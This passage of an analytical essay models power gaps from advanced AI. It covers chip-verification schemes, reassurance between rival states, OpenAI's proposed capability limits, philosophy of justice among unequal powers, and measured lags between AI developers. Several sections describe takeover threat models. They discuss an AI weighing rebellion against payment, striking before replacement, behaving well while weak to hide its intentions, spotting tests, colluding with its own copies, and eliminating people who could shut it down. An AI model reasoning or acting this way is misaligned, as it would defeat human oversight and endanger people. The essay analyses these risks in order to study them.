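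A leading state may prefer to promise only that it won't threaten other states' survival, for example by agreeing not to develop defences that would make their nuclear weapons useless. It could then keep most of the benefits of its lead. But a lagging state will lose bargaining power as it falls further behind, so it has reason to demand now that the lead itself be limited.

States would also have to trust the chips. Two blocs could each supply a security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors could also test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. But a single compromised chip may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model, and they would have only a 0.1 percent chance of catching it.

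Aarne and Petrie also describe chips that accept new rules only if all or most member states sign them, so no state can suddenly abandon the agreement. This makes promises more durable, but a state that secretly found a way around the protection and then refused to sign the fix could become the only one free of the rules. The proposal looks most useful for showing that states haven't openly broken limits on large amounts of computing, and less reliable against small, secret violations.

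### Reassuring rivals who fear a decisive lead

If no agreement prevents one state from gaining a decisive lead, its rivals need some other reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* compares ways the United States could provide it.

A government wouldn't prove much about its intentions by spending a lot of money on reassurance, because one that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would have even more reason to avoid an early war and would spend the money too. A penalty that a government suffers only if it breaks its promise can work, but it has to be larger than the gain from domination. Public anger is probably too weak a penalty. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, and foreign governments would by then have lost much of their ability to retaliate.

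Intentions can also change. Suppose a rival would lose 10 units from an early war and 100 from being dominated. If it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive lead, it will stay at peace only if it sees at most a 10 percent chance that a future American government will use that lead against it. If it thinks the United States has only a 30 percent chance of gaining the lead, it can tolerate up to a 33 percent chance that the lead, once gained, will be used against it.

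The paper suggests writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. It also considers more speculative methods, such as keeping some American AI chips in a country the United States doesn't control and using them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a country with a decisive lead might be able to take them back by force, or might no longer need them.

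Another idea is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. These weapons would have to make up most of the American arsenal, and both sides would have reason to fool their sensors. A missile that disables itself when it crosses a border would be simpler, because it only needs to track its own location.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent for automatic penalties. A participant could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. The equivalent for AI might be a mechanism that cuts power to military data centres after a first strike. The United States could evade it by building new systems without the mechanism, so its rivals would still need a way to search for hidden systems.

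None of these methods is a convincing guarantee against a government determined to dominate, because the lead that gives it a reason to break its promise also helps it escape the penalty.

### A limit that outsiders can't measure

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading developers agree on how far AI may surpass human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding.

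Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so a limit on capability would presumably set a minimum score.

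But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can make it much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while making its models far more powerful.

Suppose a company values the outcome at 10 if it and its rival both keep to the limit, 9 if only the company breaks it, 2 if only the rival breaks it, and 5 if both break it. The company would prefer that both keep to the limit, but it will do so itself only if it is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will too. At first it is 60 percent sure.

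| Chance that a rival passes the test | If it keeps to the limit | If it breaks the limit | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that is hard to game | 95% | 20% | 88% |
| Test that is easy to game | 95% | 95% | 60% |

If its rival passes the harder test, the company can be confident enough to keep to the limit. Passing the easier test gives no evidence that the rival is complying, because a cheating rival would also pass, so both companies may break a limit they wanted to keep.

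A developer might also submit a weaker model for testing and keep a stronger one for its own use. To reassure anyone, the companies would need a test that accurately measures what models can do, and outsiders would need access to the companies' unreleased models.

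## Do these conditions survive a large gap in capability?

Treaties, penalties and inspections restrain the strongest agent only if others can withhold something from it or hurt it. Long before AI, philosophers similarly argued that rules of justice hold only among agents of roughly equal power.

### Justice among rough equals

The most famous statement of the claim comes from the Greek historian Thucydides. In 416 BCE Athens landed about 3,000 soldiers on Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta, and demanded that it submit. In Thucydides' account, the Athenian envoys refuse to discuss right and wrong. They say that justice is a question for sides with equal power to compel each other, and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it. The Melians reply that other neutral states will turn against Athens, and that if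 Athens ever falls, its enemies may follow the example it has set. The Melians refused to submit, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept a common authority. But he thought that a man with irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everybody as he saw fit.

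In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought our humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us and they could own no property against our will. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that law makes sense among people partly because nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest must sleep. An advanced AI wouldn't need to sleep, and a plot against one copy might leave the others running.

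Many philosophers reject the idea that justice requires equal power. A newborn baby can't retaliate against anyone who harms it, yet most people think it has rights. Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that theories built on a bargain among equals wrongly leave out nonhuman animals and people with severe disabilities. Bostrom gives an everyday example in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). If the other passengers in a sleeping compartment have all asked to keep the window open, you may have a moral reason to respect their wishes even if you are strong enough to ignore them.

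This reply is convincing about what the strong owe the weak, but it doesn't establish what the strong will do. Even if Hume was wrong that his creatures would have no rights, he may still have been right that only our kindness would protect them.

### How each reason for restraint weakens

If self-interest is all that restrains the strongest agent, the effect of a larger gap depends on why it was holding back.

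| Reason to hold back | What changes as the gap grows | How restraint weakens |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt might fail | The chance of winning approaches 1 | Its price rises gradually, then no price is enough |
| Fighting is wasteful | The stronger side loses less by fighting | Peace can last, but the weaker side's share shrinks |
| The others could unite | The strongest catches up with all of them combined | It ends at a threshold |
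| A ruler needs supporters | Machines can do their work | More supporters must refuse together, until refusal has no effect |
| Trade is worth more than theft | Theft becomes cheaper | It ends at a different point for each resource |
| The weak are hardly worth removing | They become cheaper to guard against and to remove | It may weaken or grow stronger |

Paying an AI not to rebel stops working with little warning as its chance of a successful rebellion rises. In Forethought's proposal, an AI that was 90 percent sure of being paid would want about $81 if its chance of success was 50 percent. It would want $220 at 80 percent and $450 at 89 percent, but no sum would be enough at 90 percent. People can raise this threshold by becoming more trustworthy, but only up to 100 percent.

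In the first bargaining example, the stronger side had an 80 percent chance of winning and would lose 0.1 by fighting, so the weaker side could get up to 30 percent of the prize. With a 95 percent chance and a loss of 0.05, the weaker side can get up to 10 percent, and with a 99 percent chance and a loss of 0.01, only 2 percent. Powell shows that in his model, two states that know everything about each other never fight, however unequal they are, because the state that prefers the present division always offers the other just enough to prevent an attack. But if the weaker side needs 5 percent to survive, it can accept 10 percent but not 2, and at 2 percent it would have nothing to lose by fighting, even with only a 1 percent chance of winning.

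In the earlier four-agent example, the strongest agent goes from being the others' victim to ruling alone as soon as it is stronger than all of them combined. In practice, an agent can reach this threshold sooner, because only rivals who actually fight count. An agent with 40 units of strength is weaker than rivals with 60, but if half of their strength stays out of the fight, it faces only 30. Qin used bribes and rumours to keep its rivals apart, and a persuasive AI might do this better.

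Myerson's captains relied on their ruler's need for supporters, which weakens as machines take over the supporters' work. Suppose a ruler must fill 60 posts, and 100 people are able to fill them. Without machines, he falls once 41 people refuse. If machines fill 30 of the posts, 71 people must refuse, and if machines fill 50, 91 must. The people lose most of their influence while he still needs some of them, because it becomes so hard for enough of them to act together. Once machines fill all 60 posts, no person's refusal matters. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, in an attempt to keep some refusals possible even after machines fill the posts.

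Trade fails one resource at a time. An AI that can easily seize power stations but not farmland may take the power stations and keep buying food for its human workers. People could therefore lose their property gradually, although each loss would be sudden.

A strong agent can have less reason to eliminate a weak rival, because guarding against it takes few resources. In the models of patient rivals, victory was attractive because it ended the need for arms. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 will give up as much as 99 times what it spends each year on guarding against a rival to be rid of it. If it spends 30 units a year, it will give up as many as 2,970. If the rival is so weak that guarding takes only 0.01 units a year, it will give up less than 1.

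But people may never be that easy to guard against if they could switch an AI off or build a competitor. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself might first end its dependence on people and then make sure they could never disable it, in the extreme case by killing them. Whether this would benefit the AI depends on how much effort removing people would take compared with watching them. Both take less effort as the gap grows, so the size of the gap alone doesn't settle the question.

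### A gap that lasts and a gap that grows

A large gap in capability can be peaceful if it is stable and the weaker side accepts a small share of the benefits. According to Powell, each side's share doesn't have to match its power exactly. If each side is certain to lose at least 5 percent of the prize's value by fighting, a mismatch of up to 5 percentage points creates no risk of war, even if neither knows the other's exact costs.

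A gap that is about to open is more dangerous than one that already exists. In the earlier two-period example, where the winner of a war takes both prizes, suppose A's chance of winning is 5 percent in each period. Attacking is worth 0.05 × 2 − 0.1 = 0, so A has no reason to attack, even if B gives it nothing.

Now suppose A's chance of winning is 60 percent today and 5 percent tomorrow. Attacking today is worth 1.1 to A, and B can credibly offer only 1, so A attacks even though it is the stronger side today. If there were a third prize, A would attack even with a 40 percent chance today. A declining side is willing to attack at lower odds when the rewards of dominance last longer.

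Peace is therefore most likely to break down before the gap opens, even though weaker agents are in the most danger afterwards. An agent that expects to become dominant has reason to keep its rivals calm until then, so an AI's good behaviour while it is weak would be little evidence of how it would use a larger lead.

An AI can also be the declining side. If it learns that its developer will soon replace it with a new version, it may act at once, even if it expects to fail. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could in principle fake this situation to expose a dangerous AI, though only with extreme care in an isolated environment. A developer that replaces its models every few months gives each one a reason to act before it is replaced, unless the models don't mind being replaced or expect their successors to share their goals.

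### Reasons the strongest might still hold back

Even an agent strong enough to win may not know that it is. Forethought points out that an AI may suspect that an apparent chance to take over is a test or is being monitored. If it is sure of winning a real fight but sees a 20 percent chance that the opportunity is a trap, it would estimate its chance of success at only 80 percent. It could still prefer to cooperate if it sees a 90 percent chance of receiving the payment promised for cooperating.

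Uncertainty about whether it is being tested helps deter an AI from attacking, but an AI that gets better at recognising tests will be less uncertain. The uncertainty can also make an attack more likely, because an AI that mistakes a real opportunity for a harmless simulation may attack without considering the consequences.

The strongest agent may also have to answer to someone stronger later, as the Melians warned. The Athenians said this didn't frighten them, because a victorious Sparta would treat them less harshly than their own rebellious subjects would. In 405 BCE Athens lost its fleet. The historian Xenophon writes that nobody in the city slept that night, because people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy Athens, but Sparta refused. The Melians' warning was reasonable, but it didn't save Melos, because the Athenians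 thought the risk was acceptable.

Bostrom extends the argument to rivals that nobody on Earth can observe. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations elsewhere in a vast universe, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. If they share norms, an AI that is by far the strongest agent on Earth may still be a junior member of a much larger society.

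The host could influence the AI without reaching Earth. It could predict how the AI behaves and adjust its own actions in the regions it controls. An AI that cares about those regions would then have a reason to follow the host's norms.

Suppose seizing control is certain to succeed and worth 1, and an agreed share is worth 0.5. If the host's punishment for conquest would leave the AI with nothing, the AI holds back only when it thinks punishment is more than 50 percent likely. If the punishment would be a loss of 10, a chance of about 5 percent is enough. But the AI also has to consider that the host might reward conquest instead, and it has little evidence about which is more likely.

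Bostrom acknowledges that some prudential reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on uncertainties that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have. The norms also might not protect people, since an AI could obey the host perfectly and still leave them with very little. Bostrom lists giving more powerful civilisations more votes as one way the host might weigh its members' wishes, and he suggests that an exclusive focus on human welfare may be objectionable.

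An AI seeking to rule might also worry about division among its own copies. Forethought asks whether copies of an AI would care about one another's pay. If each valued another copy's income as much as its own, paying one copy 10 cents a day would secure the cooperation of all of them. If each cared only about itself, paying a million copies at that rate would cost $100,000 a day.

Selfish copies of an AI would also have trouble taking over together. They could purge one another afterwards, like the members of a junta, so they might want protective rules before seizing power. Copies with one shared goal wouldn't face this problem. Bengio and colleagues think instances of the same AI, and improved versions of it, may collude naturally if they have the same goals. Fear of conflict among copies therefore restrains an AI only to the extent that the copies want different things, and the rules they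 would want might protect only the copies. The same fear could also make an AI reluctant to build a more capable successor, which would slow the growth of the capability gap.

Valuing restraint for its own sake can still keep an agent from seizing power when victory is certain and nobody is watching. In the earlier example, an agent that was sure to win chose an equal share only if its aversion to ruling others lowered the value of victory by more than 0.5. If additional resources quickly lose value for the agent (a = 0.1 in the earlier formula), half of everything is worth 0.93 to it, so an aversion of about 0.07 is enough.

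Risk aversion can therefore make a mild moral objection enough to deter an agent from seizing power, which is a reason to train for both. But a large gap in capability also makes mistakes in that training harder to correct, because people may not discover that the objection is missing or too weak until they can no longer change it.

### Balances that leave people out

Bengio and colleagues argue that negotiation relies on a balance of power. Two countries that can destroy each other have a stable reason for peace, but that reason disappears if one finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty. By the same reasoning, a deal between people and an AI would probably last only until the AI could take over. The paper also compares AIs to an invasive species. A predator would lose its food if it wiped out its prey, but an invasive species competes with native species for the same niche, and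 companies design AIs to do the work that people do.

The argument is strongest for an AI that cooperates only because it fears defeat. It doesn't show that the AI would attack people who already accepted its terms, since the states in Powell's model can stay at peace however unequal they are. But those terms could be very bad for people, even if peace holds.

Several powerful AIs might keep one another in check, as some people hope, without protecting humanity. Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5 in the coalition model, and humanity is a fourth agent. If humanity has a power of 2, it survives, because the AIs with powers of 3 and 4 prefer it to the strongest AI as a partner. If it has a power of 0.5, the three AIs expel it and remain safe from one another. In this model, humanity can survive without matching the AIs' power, but it needs enough to affect which coalition wins.

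Bengio and colleagues note that AIs with different goals may find it rational to cooperate at people's expense. Cooperation may also be easier for AIs than for people, because they can communicate faster and perhaps inspect one another's workings. Friendly AIs might also be unable to protect people. If an attacker released an engineered virus, a friendly AI might design a vaccine quickly, but testing and producing it would still take months.

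European powers made this kind of bargain over Africa at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming territory, partly to avoid fighting one another. No African ruler took part. Europeans controlled roughly a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914.

Rivalry among strong states sometimes helped weaker ones. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia bought modern rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Siam kept its independence partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies, although it had to give up territory to both. Weaker states did best when at least one great power gained from their survival. In a world of rival AIs, people would similarly be safer if some of the AIs needed or valued them, and if those AIs were strong enough to affect what happened to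 people.

### How large are the gaps now?

No one can yet measure how much more powerful an AI is than everyone else, but researchers have measured gaps between AI developers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best public closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

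Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking and other cybersecurity skills. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could widen, leaving Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

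The gap in computing capacity is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it equals about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of about 3 to 12 percent. They expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

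This is only one site, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed it. But the gap in chip production is also large. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. A developer whose best model is only three months behind may therefore still be unable to run nearly as many copies.

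A gap in capability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. A developer with a three-month lead is about 1.7 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month.

These comparisons cover only public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and people's ability to control it is widening dangerously fast. Their accounts aren't measurements, but the sources may know about systems that outsiders can't test.

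None of these figures measures anyone's chance of winning a conflict. A three-month lead results in dominance only if the leader can do something in that time that the others can't undo, and the leader can do more in three months when AI is improving faster.
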